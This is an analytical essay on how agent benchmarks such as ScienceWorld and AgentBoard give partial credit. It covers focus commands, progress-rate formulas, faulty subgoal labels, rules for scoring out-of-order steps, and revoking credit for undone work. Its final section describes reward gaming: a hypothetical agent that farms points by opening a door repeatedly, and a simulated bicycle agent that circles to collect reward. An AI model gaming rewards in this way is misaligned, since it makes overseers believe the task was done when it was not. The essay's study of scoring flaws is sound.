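A failed episode could also receive a negative score. The evidence for this is weak. *Knowledge-enhanced Agents for Interactive Text Games* describes an agent, KG-A2C, that receives its running score as a binary string with an extra digit at the front to mark a negative total. But KG-A2C is older than ScienceWorld, so the extra digit may come from its use in other games.

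The results from Wang and colleagues suggest that they, at least, didn't include large negative scores in their averages. Their random baseline averaged 0.63 on the task of finding a non-living thing, so it almost certainly used the focus command in most of its runs. It presumably used the command about as often when the task was to find a living thing, and most of its choices must have been wrong. If each wrong focus had counted as −1, the average would have been well below zero, but it was 0.03, and none of the 180 averages in their results is negative. Either a wrong focus didn't produce a negative score in this task or the researchers replaced the negative scores before averaging.

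Neither of these two studies describes a rule for turning a negative score into one on the usual scale, and the choice can matter. Suppose an agent attempts the freezing task ten times. It finishes four runs, runs out of steps with 5 points in three, and focuses on the wrong object in the other three after earning 2 points. If each failure counts as −100, the average is

$$\frac{4 \times 100 + 3 \times 5 - 3 \times 100}{10} = 11.5$$

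The average is 41.5 if a failure counts as 0, and 42.1 if the agent keeps the points it had before the mistake. The success rate is 40% in every case.

Setting failures to zero and keeping the earlier points give almost the same result here, because the agent made its mistake early. The results can differ a lot in tasks that use the focus action several times. For example, in a life-stage task with five equally weighted stages, an agent that got the first three right and the fourth wrong would have 60 points if it kept its earlier points and none if failures were set to zero.

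Stopping rules can also differ between studies. *Knowledge-enhanced Agents for Interactive Text Games* describes only two ways for an evaluation to end, completing the task or reaching the 100-step limit. A study that let its agents continue after focusing on the wrong object would probably report higher scores for the same behaviour.

### Agents that can see their own marks

In some studies, the agent also sees the score, which the simulator returns after every action. Swift, for example, reads the running score and its last ten actions, each with the points it earned. An agent with this information can type "focus on orange juice", see the score jump and know that it picked the right object.

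*Knowledge-enhanced Agents for Interactive Text Games* tests how much this kind of memory helps. In the study, three other agents received a list of the actions that had earned points so far in the episode, during both training and testing. Their average scores over ten tasks rose only slightly, from 18.2 to 18.6 for KG-A2C, from 18.1 to 18.4 for DRRN (the best agent in Wang and colleagues' study), and from 11.4 to 12.3 for a language model called RoBERTa. Swift averaged 24.7 points with its action history and 27.9 without it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing which actions earned points, since the lists also remind the agent what it has done.

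The study calls an action "correct" if it yields a reward, but this definition doesn't always work well with ScienceWorld's ordered list of subgoals. An agent that freezes the juice before focusing on it gets no reward when the juice turns solid, so its memory of successes leaves out the most important thing it did, but may include putting the juice in the fridge.

### Does the focus action measure intention or obedience?

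Wang and colleagues included the focus action to rule out accidental success, such as ice that melts on a counter while the agent is elsewhere. The action also identifies which object to score. A kitchen can contain several portions of water, say one in a cup and one in the sink, and when the task is to boil water, the scorer tracks the portion the agent has focused on.

But a focus command is poor evidence of intention. The random baseline has no intentions, and it earned most of the points on the non-living-thing task. In the freezing task, the instructions tell the agent to focus on the substance first, so complying shows that the agent can find the juice and follow an instruction. Finding the juice takes some exploration, particularly if the fridge is closed, but no knowledge of freezing.

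Descriptions of the command also differ. Wang and colleagues' list of actions defines "focus on" as to "signal intent on a task object". Ma and colleagues' prompt for language models describes it as "Direct attention to a particular object", a few lines after explaining "look at" as examining an object closely. A model given only the prompt's description could reasonably focus on a thermometer to read it.

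Skipping the declaration justifies some deduction, because the task text says to focus first and following instructions can be considered part of competence. A laboratory technician who ignored an instruction to label a sample before testing it would also have made an error. But this doesn't justify the size of the deduction in the orange-juice example, where an agent that does the whole experiment without the declaration gets 5 points and one that makes the declaration and stops gets almost 70.

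This objection is strongest for tasks that require a physical change, such as freezing, melting or growing a plant. In the life-span and melting-point tasks, the agent needs some way to give its answer, and "focus on" works as well as any other. For the physical tasks, a tester could report separately whether the agent made the declaration and whether the juice froze. Ma and colleagues went further and left out the focus action when they rewrote the subgoals for this task.

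### Steam that appears only some of the time

A fault in ScienceWorld, separate from its scoring rule, can change an agent's score. A bug report on the project's GitHub page describes a short sequence of commands that doesn't always produce the same result. The user loaded the first variation of the boiling task, teleported to the kitchen and entered "pour counter into sink", which tips a bowl of fruit and a drawer into the sink. The user then turned on the tap and set fire to the drawer with a lighter.

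The room description should then list steam in the sink. The steam was missing from six of the first eight identical runs and from four of eight more. The report attributes this to non-determinism in the simulator's Scala code, meaning that the program can behave differently given the same starting state and commands.

The report doesn't include any scores, but an agent can complete the boiling task only if the water becomes a gas. If the missing steam reflects the simulator's actual state, two agents that typed the same commands could get different scores. The user tried only one unusual sequence, so it's unclear whether an ordinary pot on a stove has the same problem.

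Repeated runs would reveal this kind of noise. Wang and colleagues repeated the training and testing of their reinforcement-learning agents, usually five times, but ran their two largest models only once on each test variation. Replaying a few identical command sequences before comparing agents on the change-of-state tasks would help show how much of a score difference comes from the simulator itself.

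## How AgentBoard replaced ScienceWorld's score with a progress rate

Ma and colleagues built AgentBoard to compare language models across nine environments with one measure of partial credit. The environments are ScienceWorld, household chores (AlfWorld), a grid of rooms (BabyAI), the Jericho text adventures, planning puzzles such as stacking blocks, an online shop (WebShop), a set of working websites (WebArena) and two collections of tasks that use tools such as spreadsheets and film databases. AgentBoard has just over 1,000 tasks, 90 of them from ScienceWorld, and an agent gets up to 30 turns.

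Each environment had its own scoring, so a score of 40 meant different things in different environments. The progress rate runs from 0 to 1 in all of them, and a task counts as a success when its progress rate reaches 1.

### Two formulas

Some environments let a program compare the present state directly with the desired one. There, the progress rate after step $t$ is

$$r_t^{\text{match}} = \max_{0 \le i \le t} f(s_i, g)$$

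Here $g$ is the goal state, $s_i$ is the state after step $i$, and $f$ measures their similarity from 0 to 1. The maximum covers every step so far, so progress never falls. Suppose the goal is to have block A on block B and block B on the table. If both blocks are on the table, one of the two conditions holds and $f$ is 0.5. The formula gives 0.5 even if both blocks started on the table, although Ma and colleagues describe progress as starting at 0.

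ScienceWorld has many possible states between a carton of juice and a frozen one, and no obvious way to rank them. For this kind of environment, AgentBoard uses subgoals:

$$r_t^{\text{subgoal}} = \frac{1}{K} \, \max_{0 \le i \le t} \, \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k)$$

$K$ is the number of subgoals in the task, and $g_k$ is the $k$-th subgoal. In this formula, $f$ is 1 if the state matches the subgoal and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the subgoals that match at step $i$, and dividing the highest count so far by $K$ gives a fraction of the task's subgoals.

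Read literally, this formula looks at one step at a time, which would make it very hard to score well. An agent that has to put a clean bowl in the fridge reads that it has picked up the bowl at one step and that it has cleaned it at another. No single step matches both subgoals. But in a worked example from their conference slides, Ma and colleagues give this agent 0.25 for finding the bowl, 0.5 for picking it up, 0.5 while it walks to the sink, 0.75 for cleaning the bowl and 1 for putting it in the fridge. The scorer must therefore keep each match once the agent has made it. A formula that fits the example puts the maximum inside the sum:

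$$r_t = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_{0 \le i \le t} f(s_i, g_k)$$

Neither version accounts for the order in which an agent meets the subgoals. Ma and colleagues describe the subgoals as a sequence in which each one leads to the next, but both versions are sums, so an agent that meets the last subgoal first gets credit for it immediately.

### Subgoals as text patterns

Because Ma and colleagues found ScienceWorld's main subgoals too sparse and its credit for necessary steps too small, they replaced its main and optional subgoals with a single list of what they call necessary observations. A graduate student played each task and recorded the lines of text that an agent has to see on the way to the goal. Each line became a pattern, and each pattern in a task has equal weight. AgentBoard's published task file has six patterns for freezing orange juice in the kitchen:

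1. You move to the kitchen.
2. You move the thermometer to the inventory.
3. The freezer is now open.
4. The fridge is now open.
5. The thermometer measures a temperature of some number of degrees Celsius.
6. Solid orange juice.

The patterns are regular expressions, which can match text that varies. The temperature pattern accepts any whole number from −999 to 999, so the agent can earn that subgoal by pointing the thermometer at the stove.

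AgentBoard's scorer checks the text that the agent reads, whereas ScienceWorld's checks the state of the juice. This makes AgentBoard's method easy to use in other environments, but its score can differ from what happened in the simulation. An agent that freezes the juice and never looks at it misses the sixth pattern. In a task about melting ice, one pattern is "a substance called water", which an agent could match by turning on the kitchen tap and looking in the sink.

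The five juice agents from the previous section illustrate the change if we assume that all of them walk to the kitchen, none uses the thermometer, and those that freeze the juice look at it afterwards.

| Agent | ScienceWorld's score, with the weights assumed earlier | Patterns matched | Progress rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focuses, then stops | 68–70 | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Freezes the juice, never focuses | 5 | 4 of 6 | 67% |
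| Freezes the juice, then focuses | 38 | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Focuses, runs out of time with the juice in the freezer | 72 | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Focuses, then freezes the juice | 100 | 4 of 6 | 67% |

The new ranking is much more sensible. All three agents that froze the juice now score above the two that didn't, and the focus command makes no difference. But none of the three counts as a success, because none took a temperature. The last agent, which met all of ScienceWorld's requirements and got full marks there, now counts as a failure.

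### The price of a single list

A fixed list of observations only works if every good solution produces the same ones, which is often not the case in ScienceWorld. Several rooms may have a thermometer, and an agent can boil a liquid on a stove or in a blast furnace. The same state could then count as different amounts of progress on different routes.

Ma and colleagues solved this by rewriting the instructions of 36 of the 90 ScienceWorld items so that only one set of subgoals fits. For example, they changed "vaporize liquid" to "vaporize liquid with a stove". The instructions for the juice task now specify the kitchen, a metal pot, a freezer, a thermometer and a fridge. An agent can still take detours between subgoals but can't choose a different method.

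AgentBoard states that the changes affect less than 5% of its problems and don't make the tasks easier or harder. The 5% figure is right for AgentBoard as a whole, but the claim about difficulty is hard to accept for ScienceWorld. Wang and colleagues sometimes removed the obvious tool on purpose, for example by breaking the stove, to see whether an agent could find another. Naming the tool and the room removes most of that challenge.

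The classification tasks changed even more. In ScienceWorld, the agent has to find a living thing and work out what counts as one. In AgentBoard's file, the matching items name the object to find, such as a dove egg, a painting or a kitchen counter. These 18 items, out of 90, no longer test whether the agent can classify anything.

An agent can also lose marks for a correct result if it doesn't follow the fixed route. In one item, which has ten subgoals, the agent must melt ice from the kitchen in the foundry's blast furnace. An agent that takes the ice out of the freezer, leaves it on the counter and watches it melt has produced liquid water, but it gets 3 out of 10.

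AgentBoard's 90 items also leave out four of ScienceWorld's ten topics: circuits, growing plants, forces and genetics. The metal-fork experiment is missing, as are the tasks with the longest worked solutions. Life spans account for three of ScienceWorld's thirty tasks but 27 of AgentBoard's 90 items. In 18 of those 27, the only subgoals are to go outside and to pick the right animal, so an agent completes half of them by going outside.

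Across all the tasks in the file, an agent that only walked outside would average about 17%, which is a useful baseline for reading the results of weak models.

### Shuffled lists and wrong labels

At least ten of the 90 subgoal lists in the file are in an order that an agent could not follow. Item 1 requires the agent to focus on a giant tortoise egg before moving outside, where the egg is. Item 12, a melting-point task, lists the answer first, then the thermometer, and entering the kitchen last.

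This is harmless under a formula that ignores order. But if someone reused the file with a rule like ScienceWorld's, which credits a main subgoal only after the earlier ones are complete, those ten items would be impossible to score properly.

Other faults do affect the score:

- In item 11, the agent has to measure the melting point of gallium, then focus on the orange box if it is above 10°C and on the yellow box if it is below 50°C. Gallium melts at about 30°C, so both boxes are right. The file accepts only orange.
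- In item 17, a stray comma precedes "You move to the living room". Unless the scoring program removes it, no observation can match. The most an agent can get is 4 out of 5, and success is impossible.
- In item 51, the answer to a life-span question is the single word "tortoise". An agent that goes outside and looks around will probably read that word in the description of the garden, and so finish the task without answering.
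- Item 46 lists the same paint-pouring pattern twice, so one pour earns two subgoals.

Ma and colleagues checked their labels in three stages. Annotators reviewed their own items, then two other people inspected a sample of 5 to 10 items per environment, and finally someone who knew the tasks well sampled the items again. The sampled inspection found errors in 25% of the Jericho items and in none of the ScienceWorld items.

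A clean sample of that size is weak evidence, though. Suppose four of the 90 items are faulty. The chance that a random sample of ten includes none of them is

$$\frac{80 \times 79 \times 78 \times 77}{90 \times 89 \times 88 \times 87} \approx 0.62$$

If four of the 90 items are faulty, a random sample of five has about a 0.79 chance of containing none of them. Four faulty items can move an average by only a few points, which is small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and the other models, but not compared with the gaps between models with neighbouring scores.

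### Do people agree with the progress rate?

Ma and colleagues also compared the progress rate with human judgement. For each of eight tasks, they collected 60 runs by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-67b. Four raters read each run and its task description and rated the agent's progress as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, without seeing the automatic score. The Pearson correlation between the average human rating and the progress rate was above 0.95 on every task, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

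These correlations are decent evidence that the progress rate isn't arbitrary. Someone who reads a run and someone who sees only its score will usually agree on whether the agent made no progress, made some progress or finished. The correlations would have been lower if the text patterns had often missed what agents did.

The 0.95 figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the raters were four of the paper's authors. The authors also wrote the subgoals, so the raters already shared the view of progress that the score is based on. Outside raters might have given more weight to a frozen carton of juice and less to an open fridge.

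The other problem is that a few easy cases can produce a high correlation. Suppose that 26 of the 60 runs achieve nothing and 26 are perfect, and that the raters and the program agree on all of them. In the other eight, both give scores of 0.25 or 0.75, but with no relation between the two. The correlation is then

$$\frac{52 \times 0.25}{52 \times 0.25 + 8 \times 0.0625} \approx 0.96$$

So the correlation could be above 0.95 even if the progress rate were useless for partial runs, the only runs it was designed for. The real runs probably weren't split that neatly, but those of GPT-4 and two much weaker models would tend to fall towards opposite ends. A correlation for the unfinished runs alone would show whether the progress rate works for them.

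The study also doesn't test whether progress predicts anything else, such as whether an agent at 80% would finish given ten more turns.

### What the models scored

Current models are far stronger than those in these results from 2023 and 2024, but the results still show how the progress rate behaves. Each cell in this table gives the progress rate and then the success rate, in percent.

| Model | ScienceWorld | WebShop | Average of all nine |
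|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.8 / 52.2 | 76.5 / 39.0 | 70.0 / 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 32.0 / 11.1 | 74.6 / 37.8 | 48.9 / 26.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31.9 / 18.9 | 76.4 / 35.1 | 41.4 / 19.7 |
| CodeLlama-13b | 9.6 / 2.2 | 65.5 / 25.9 | 25.8 / 10.0 |
| Mistral-7b | 15.8 / 2.2 | 68.2 / 13.9 | 24.6 / 3.9 |
| Llama2-13b | 1.1 / 0.0 | 63.5 / 10.8 | 18.9 / 2.1 |

GPT-4 completed about half of the ScienceWorld items. The runs it didn't complete must have averaged

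$$\frac{78.8 - 52.2}{100 - 52.2} \approx 56\%$$

so a typical failure still got more than halfway. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had practically the same progress on ScienceWorld, but GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded on 17 items and Claude 2 on 10.

In repeated runs on ScienceWorld, GPT-4 averaged 78.3% progress, with a spread of 3.0 points either way, while its success rate varied by 9.6 points. This supports the idea that partial credit gives a steadier measure. But GPT-3.5-Turbo's progress was still unsteady, averaging only 17.5% with a spread of 13.3 points, so its 31.9% in the main results was evidently a lucky run.

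Ma and colleagues' main example of what the progress rate adds is a comparison of Mistral-7b and Llama2-13b. Both models' success rates are close to zero, but Mistral-7b's progress rate is 5.7 points higher, and Ma and colleagues conclude that it is generally the better agent. Three-fifths of that lead comes from two of the nine environments, ScienceWorld and the database-query tasks. On ScienceWorld, Mistral-7b scores 15.8% and Llama2-13b scores 1.1%. Mistral-7b's score is slightly below what an agent would get by walking outside every time, and Llama2-13b's means that it rarely managed even that. The progress rate does show a real difference, but that difference may be little more than the ability to type a valid command that makes some progress.

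WebShop, where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description, has the opposite problem. Even weak models such as Mistral-7b and CodeLlama-13b reach 65–70% progress but succeed in only 14–26% of tasks. GPT-4 leads Mistral-7b by 8 percentage points in progress and 25 in success rate, so success rate separates the models better on WebShop.

The high floor comes from the formula. AgentBoard scores a product by the share of the shopper's conditions that it meets:

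$$f = f_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{matching attributes} + \text{matching options} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes wanted} + \text{options wanted} + 1}$$

The last term in the numerator is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise, and $f_{\text{type}}$ lowers the score when the product is the wrong type. The progress rate is the average of three such scores: the best product on the search results page, the best version of the product the agent opens, and the one it orders. Suppose a shopper wants a jacket that meets four conditions. The right jacket appears in the search results, but the agent opens and buys another that meets only two. Its progress is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67$, about what the weak models got. A third of the score depends on what the shop's search engine lists, whether or not the agent notices it.

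The overall figure is a plain average, so this floor raises every model's score. WebShop accounts for 37% of Llama2-13b's total. All nine environments use a progress scale from 0 to 1, but a progress rate of 0.65 is poor on WebShop and would be excellent on ScienceWorld for any of these models except GPT-4.

### Later versions

A Stanford database of test results includes 867 AgentBoard tasks, with results for 13 models, but records only whether each model succeeded. No model solved one ScienceWorld task about mixing yellow-green paint, and without the progress rate, a reader can't tell whether any of them got as far as making green.

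That zero may be partly due to the item's label, which requires the agent to read that it has poured "the contents of the wood cup" into the jug. Similar items in the task file also accept a line that names the paint, presumably because the simulator sometimes words it that way. If so, a model could have made the right colour and still failed.

*SkillGen* (2025) keeps the progress rate and the success rate and adds the area under the progress curve, which is larger when an agent makes its progress early. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, progress can fall, and each drop marks the point where an agent overwrote a correct entry or left a correct page. If a run meets every subgoal and still fails, a reviewer checks whether the finished state lasted, which helps separate an agent's error from a fault in the scorer.

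In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to agents that talk with a simulated user. They run each task several times and report the agent's best progress, which shows what the agent can achieve but not how often it does so.

Chong and colleagues also let the tester choose whether to reward early progress. Suppose two agents finish a task in four turns. One reaches 50% after the first turn and stays there until the last. The other makes no progress until the third turn, when it reaches 50%. The area under the progress curve is 2.0 for the first agent and 1.0 for the second. Progress per turn, which is the final progress divided by the number of turns, is 0.25 for both. They suggest using the area for tasks such as navigation, where finding the right room early prevents later confusion, and progress per turn for tasks such as booking a flight and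 a hotel, where the order doesn't matter.

Chong and colleagues use subgoals written as notes in ordinary language, such as that the agent should enable Wi-Fi. A second language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent met each one. A note can also cover the order of the agent's tool calls, which AgentBoard's formula can't. The judge would probably ignore a stray comma and accept either wording for the yellow paint. It can also make mistakes that a text pattern can't, so Chong and colleagues run it several times on each note and take the majority verdict.

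## Rules for scoring steps done out of order

ScienceWorld gives no credit for an out-of-order step, while AgentBoard's progress rate does not depend on order. Other rules are possible, and they can give very different scores for the same run.

Suppose a task has five equally weighted subgoals, which its author ordered A, B, C, D, E. An agent achieves A, C, D, and B, in that order, then runs out of steps before reaching E.

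### Five scores for one run

The most lenient rule counts subgoals in any order. The agent achieved four of the five, so it scores 4/5 = 0.8. This rule would also give full marks to an agent that completed all five in reverse order.

A stricter rule uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both the run and the author's list, with gaps allowed. Here that series is A, C, D. B is left out because the agent did it after D, but the author put it before C. The score is 3/5 = 0.6.

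Another rule keeps a pointer to the current subgoal, credits only that subgoal, and then moves the pointer to the next one. The agent gets credit for A, and the pointer moves to B. C and D earn nothing when they happen, because the pointer is still on B. When the agent achieves B, the pointer moves to C. If C and D are momentary events, such as reading a thermometer, they have already passed, and the agent scores 2/5 = 0.4. If they are lasting states, such as a door being open, both still hold when the pointer reaches them, so they earn credit and the pointer moves to E. The agent then scores 4/5 = 0.8.

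The harshest rule stops scoring at the first violation. After A, the next subgoal should be B, but the agent achieves C. It keeps the credit for A and can't earn any more, so it scores 1/5 = 0.2.

In Python, with the run written as "ACDB" and the list as "ABCDE", the rules take a few lines each:

```python
def any_order(run, goals):
    return len(set(run) & set(goals)) / len(goals)

def common_subsequence(run, goals):
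    best = [0] * (len(goals) + 1)
    for step in run:
        old = best[:]
        for i, goal in enumerate(goals, 1):
            best[i] = old[i-1] + 1 if step == goal else max(old[i], best[i-1])
    return best[-1] / len(goals)

def pointer(run, goals, lasting):
    i, true_now = 0, set()
    for step in run:
        true_now = true_now | {step} if lasting else {step}
        while i < len(goals) and goals[i] in true_now:
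            i += 1
    return i / len(goals)

def stop_at_violation(run, goals):
    i = 0
    for step in run:
        if i == len(goals) or step != goals[i]:
            break
        i += 1
    return i / len(goals)
```

The scores also rise at different moments, which matters if the agent runs out of steps early.

| Rule | After A | After C | After D | After B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any order | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
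| Longest common subsequence | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pointer, momentary events | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Pointer, lasting states | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Stop at first violation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under the longest common subsequence, going back to do B adds nothing to the score, so an agent that notices it skipped B scores the same as one that doesn't. Under the pointer with lasting states, doing B adds 0.6, because C and D then count as well.

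The choice of rule can also reverse the ranking of two agents. A second agent that achieves A and B and then stops scores 0.4 under every rule. The first agent scores higher than that under any-order counting, the same under the pointer rule with momentary events, and lower if scoring stops at the first violation.

### The same rules in published benchmarks

Some benchmarks report several of these measures. *GeoAgentBench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 53 map-analysis tasks with 117 software tools. Each task has a reference workflow, which averages 6.7 tool calls. The benchmark reports one score for using the right tools in any order, one based on the longest common subsequence, and one for the unbroken stretch at the start of the run that matches the reference exactly.

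The invented run would score 0.6 on the second measure and 0.2 on the third. Its any-order score would be 0.89 instead of 0.8 because that measure combines recall with precision, the share of the agent's own steps that were on the list. Recall is 0.8 and precision is 1, since the agent took no unnecessary steps, so their harmonic mean is 2 × 0.8 / 1.8. A high any-order score with a low score on the second measure suggests that the agent knows which tools to use but not when to use them.

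The exact-match measure is brittle. If an agent starts by inspecting its data and the reference workflow doesn't, the first step fails to match and the whole run scores 0. Yu and colleagues point out that the common-subsequence measure tolerates such harmless extra steps. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) raises the same objection to step-by-step matching, because agents that operate phones and computers often have to explore. It cites AndroidArena, a phone benchmark that adopted the longest common subsequence for this reason.

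*SeqWalker* (2026), which studies robots that follow spoken-style directions through a building, applies the stop-at-first-failure rule by scoring the share of subtasks completed before the first failure. *ComboBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can work out the steps for playing virtual-reality games, reports order preservation separately from how many steps match.

Combining order-independent and order-sensitive measures into one score is riskier than reporting them separately. *AgentLens* (2026) scores coding agents out of 100 against a set of reference states for each task. It gives up to 15 points for covering those states in any order, 20 for a measure that takes order into account, and 65 for moving through the stages of the run in a plausible problem-solving order. An agent that solves the problem by an unusual route could lose most of its points, and the total wouldn't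 show why.

### When the order of two steps matters

Swapping two steps tests whether their order matters. If the simulator doesn't allow the swap, its physics already enforces the order. If the swap is allowed but the result is wrong or unsupported, the order is a real requirement. If the result is just as good, the order was only the task author's preferred route.

Order matters most clearly when an agent must gather evidence before drawing a conclusion. Suppose an agent has to measure a substance's melting point and report whether it is above 50°C. If it reports first and measures afterwards, any-order counting still gives it full marks for completing both steps, even though the measurement played no part in its answer.

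In calculations, doing steps out of order often produces a wrong result. Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent that must convert a map to a suitable coordinate system before calculating an area. If it converts the map too late, it gets the wrong area, so checking the number catches the mistake without an order rule. Order rules are most useful where a guess could produce the right output.

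Even carefully built dependencies may not force an agent through the steps. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang et al., 2026) uses chains of subtasks, such as buying a television and later a stand that fits it. For the search chains, annotators threw out any chain in which a question relied on information from a later one. Yet with one keyword-search memory, the agent answered the last question correctly in 28% of the search chains while passing an average of 9% of the questions per chain. In the chains where it answered the last question correctly, it can therefore have passed at most about a third of the questions on average. Later questions add conditions that narrow the target, which may make the last question easier to answer than the vague first one.

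The simulator's physics already enforces much of the ordering. An agent can't take juice out of a closed fridge, so also checking whether it opened the fridge first adds nothing to the score. Embodied Agent Eval's *Action Sequencing*, a test of plans for simulated household robots, runs each plan in a simulator and records a fault, such as a wrong temporal order or a missing step, if an action is impossible at that point. A separate score measures how much of the goal the plan achieved. In the documentation's sample results for OpenAI's o1-preview, 6% of plans had a missing step and none had a wrong order.

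A simulator can only enforce what it models, though. ScienceWorld has no objection to an agent putting an untested fork in an answer box.

Any ordering that no dependency requires is the author's preference, and penalizing an agent for departing from it measures imitation. Suppose a seven-step map workflow cleans one layer and then converts another, and neither step needs the other. An agent that swaps them does equally good work but scores 6/7 = 0.86 under the longest common subsequence and 0 under exact matching. Five subgoals, A to E, can be completed in 120 orders. If the only requirement is that B comes before E, 60 of those orders are valid, but a fixed list accepts only one of them.

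### Stating only the necessary constraints

A partial order specifies only the orderings that matter, such as "B before E", and otherwise lets the agent complete subgoals in any order. It can be drawn as a graph without loops, in which arrows run from each subgoal to the ones that depend on it. The scorer credits a subgoal if the agent has already achieved every subgoal it depends on.

If "B before E" is the only constraint, the invented run scores 0.8, since the agent never tried E. If D also depends on B and is a momentary event, D came too early and the score is 3/5 = 0.6, with the deduction based on a specific dependency that others can dispute.

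Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, use such a graph to score agents on 1,170 computing tasks, such as rebuilding a shop's database from six months of messy files. A program generates each task from a complete hidden answer, so a scorer can compare the agent's files with the correct ones at any point. Each checkable part $v$ has a weight $w_v$, and the weights add up to 1. The score of the current files $s$ is

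$$\Phi(s) = \sum_{v} w_v \, \tilde{c}_v(s)$$

Here $\tilde{c}_v(s)$ is the lowest score among part $v$ and all the parts it depends on, directly or indirectly. In the shop task, the links between tables depend on the product, customer and sales tables. If the sales table is wrong, a total built on it scores zero even if it looks correct.

This rule scores only the files, so two agents that end with the same files get the same score regardless of the order of their actions. If each subgoal in the invented run depends on the one before, the rule gives 0.2 until the agent achieves B and 0.8 afterwards, the same as the pointer with lasting states. It detects a missing prerequisite, but it would not detect that an agent wrote its conclusion first and filled in the evidence later.

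A partial order can't express a choice between methods, such as melting chocolate on a stove or over a campfire. One solution is to write a list for each acceptable route, score the run against all of them, and keep the highest score. Embodied Agent Eval does this with

$$\text{PartialSucc}(\bar{a}, g) = \max_{g_i} \text{PartialSucc}(\bar{a}, g_i)$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the agent's sequence of actions and the $g_i$ are the alternative ways to meet the goal $g$. If the author of the A–E task also accepted A, C, D, B, E, the invented run would score 0.8 under the longest common subsequence instead of 0.6.

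A goal can have very many alternatives. In one of the documentation's examples, a robot has to put one candle, one cheese, one cookie and one bow in each of four baskets. Any candle can go in any basket, which allows 24 pairings for the candles alone and 24⁴ = 331,776 for all the items. That is too many to write out by hand, so the goal states the pairing as a rule and a program works out the alternatives. AgentBoard avoided the same problem by rewriting its instructions until only one route remained.

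### Temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time, and a program can check such statements automatically. The version that Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, use has the operators NEXT (true at the next step), EVENTUALLY (true at some point), ALWAYS (true at every step) and UNTIL (one thing stays true until another becomes true). The rule "measure before answering" becomes

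$$(\neg\, \text{answered}) \;\; \text{UNTIL} \;\; \text{measured}$$

where $\neg$ means "not". This version of UNTIL also requires that the measurement takes place at some point, so an agent that never measures breaks the rule as well.

A program can check the formula by working out, after each step, what remains to be satisfied. In the invented run, the formula for "not D until B" stays unchanged after A and C because the agent has done neither B nor D. It becomes false when the agent achieves D before B, and no later step can change that. The formula for "not E until B" stays unchanged through A, C and D, then becomes true when the agent achieves B. A benchmark could report this verdict alongside an order-free score of 0.8 instead of combining the two.

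Tuli and colleagues applied this to a cooking game in which an agent has to read a cookbook, collect ingredients and prepare a meal. The game gives points for following the recipe but none for reading it first, even though that is its most important rule about order. The agent they started from, trained by trial and error, opened the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 test games. The agent's results hardly changed when they removed the instructions from the game's text.

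One added formula requires the agent to open the cookbook at the next step. Another requires the agent to do every item in the recipe eventually, in any order, and relies on the game to prevent impossible steps such as eating a meal before cooking it. The agent earns an extra point for satisfying a formula and loses one for breaking it, and a broken formula can end the game. With these formulas, the agent outperformed the original in tests on more than 500 games. The cookbook formula uses NEXT, which is strict because an agent that looked round the kitchen first would break the formula. UNTIL would require only that the agent read the recipe before it started cooking.

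### Whether undone work should lose credit

Suppose the agent in the invented run achieves A, C, D and B and then undoes C. A running maximum, which AgentBoard uses, keeps the score at 0.8. Scoring only the current state gives 0.6. If D depends on C, the prerequisite rule in *Tev* also removes the credit for D, which lowers the score to 0.4.

Scoring the current state works better when the result has to last. For example, a form that was correct before the agent overwrote a field doesn't help the customer. But this method fails when a task requires a temporary condition, such as the liquid stage in ScienceWorld's freezing task. Scoring that task also requires a record of what has happened.

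Several works from 2026 revoke credit. Hu and colleagues admit a task to their collection only if damaging finished work lowers its score. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewers count a subgoal only while the recorded state supports it, and treat it as incomplete if the evidence is missing or ambiguous. They don't label a harmless detour as an error just because it brings no immediate progress.

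Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification*, work out a detailed version for robots that handle objects. Their formula for the credit that a subtask $k$ still holds at time $t$ is

$$r_k(t) = \sum_{j} \alpha_j w_j \left[ \ell_j(t) - \sum_{i \text{ undoes } j} \ell_i(t) \right]$$

Each action $j$ in the subtask has a weight $w_j$, based on how long that kind of action usually takes. The factor $\alpha_j$ is 1 for an action that succeeds, 0.5 for a failed attempt such as a slipped grasp, and 0 for an irrelevant action. The fraction $\ell_j(t)$ rises from 0 to 1 during the action. The inner sum subtracts the credit as a later action undoes the earlier one.

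If placing a block has a weight of 2, the robot has 2 points once the block is in place. If its arm later pushes the block off the stack, the credit falls to 1 point halfway through the push and to 0 at the end. The robot can earn new credit by putting the block back. The half credit for a failed grasp is also temporary, so a robot can't build up points by repeatedly grasping and slipping.

The formula can't determine which action undid which, so a model that interprets video proposes these labels and people check them. Reviewers checked the timing of all 300 benchmark recordings but only sampled the much larger set of training videos.

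### Farming a door

A rule that gives credit twice for the same action is a small inaccuracy if the score only describes a finished run, but it encourages the agent to repeat the action if the score is a training reward. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for leaving a building and 0.1 each time it opens the door, and an episode lasts 100 steps. An agent that opens the door and walks out scores 1.1, while one that opens and closes the door for the whole episode opens it 50 times and scores 5.

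Ng and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned rewards for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

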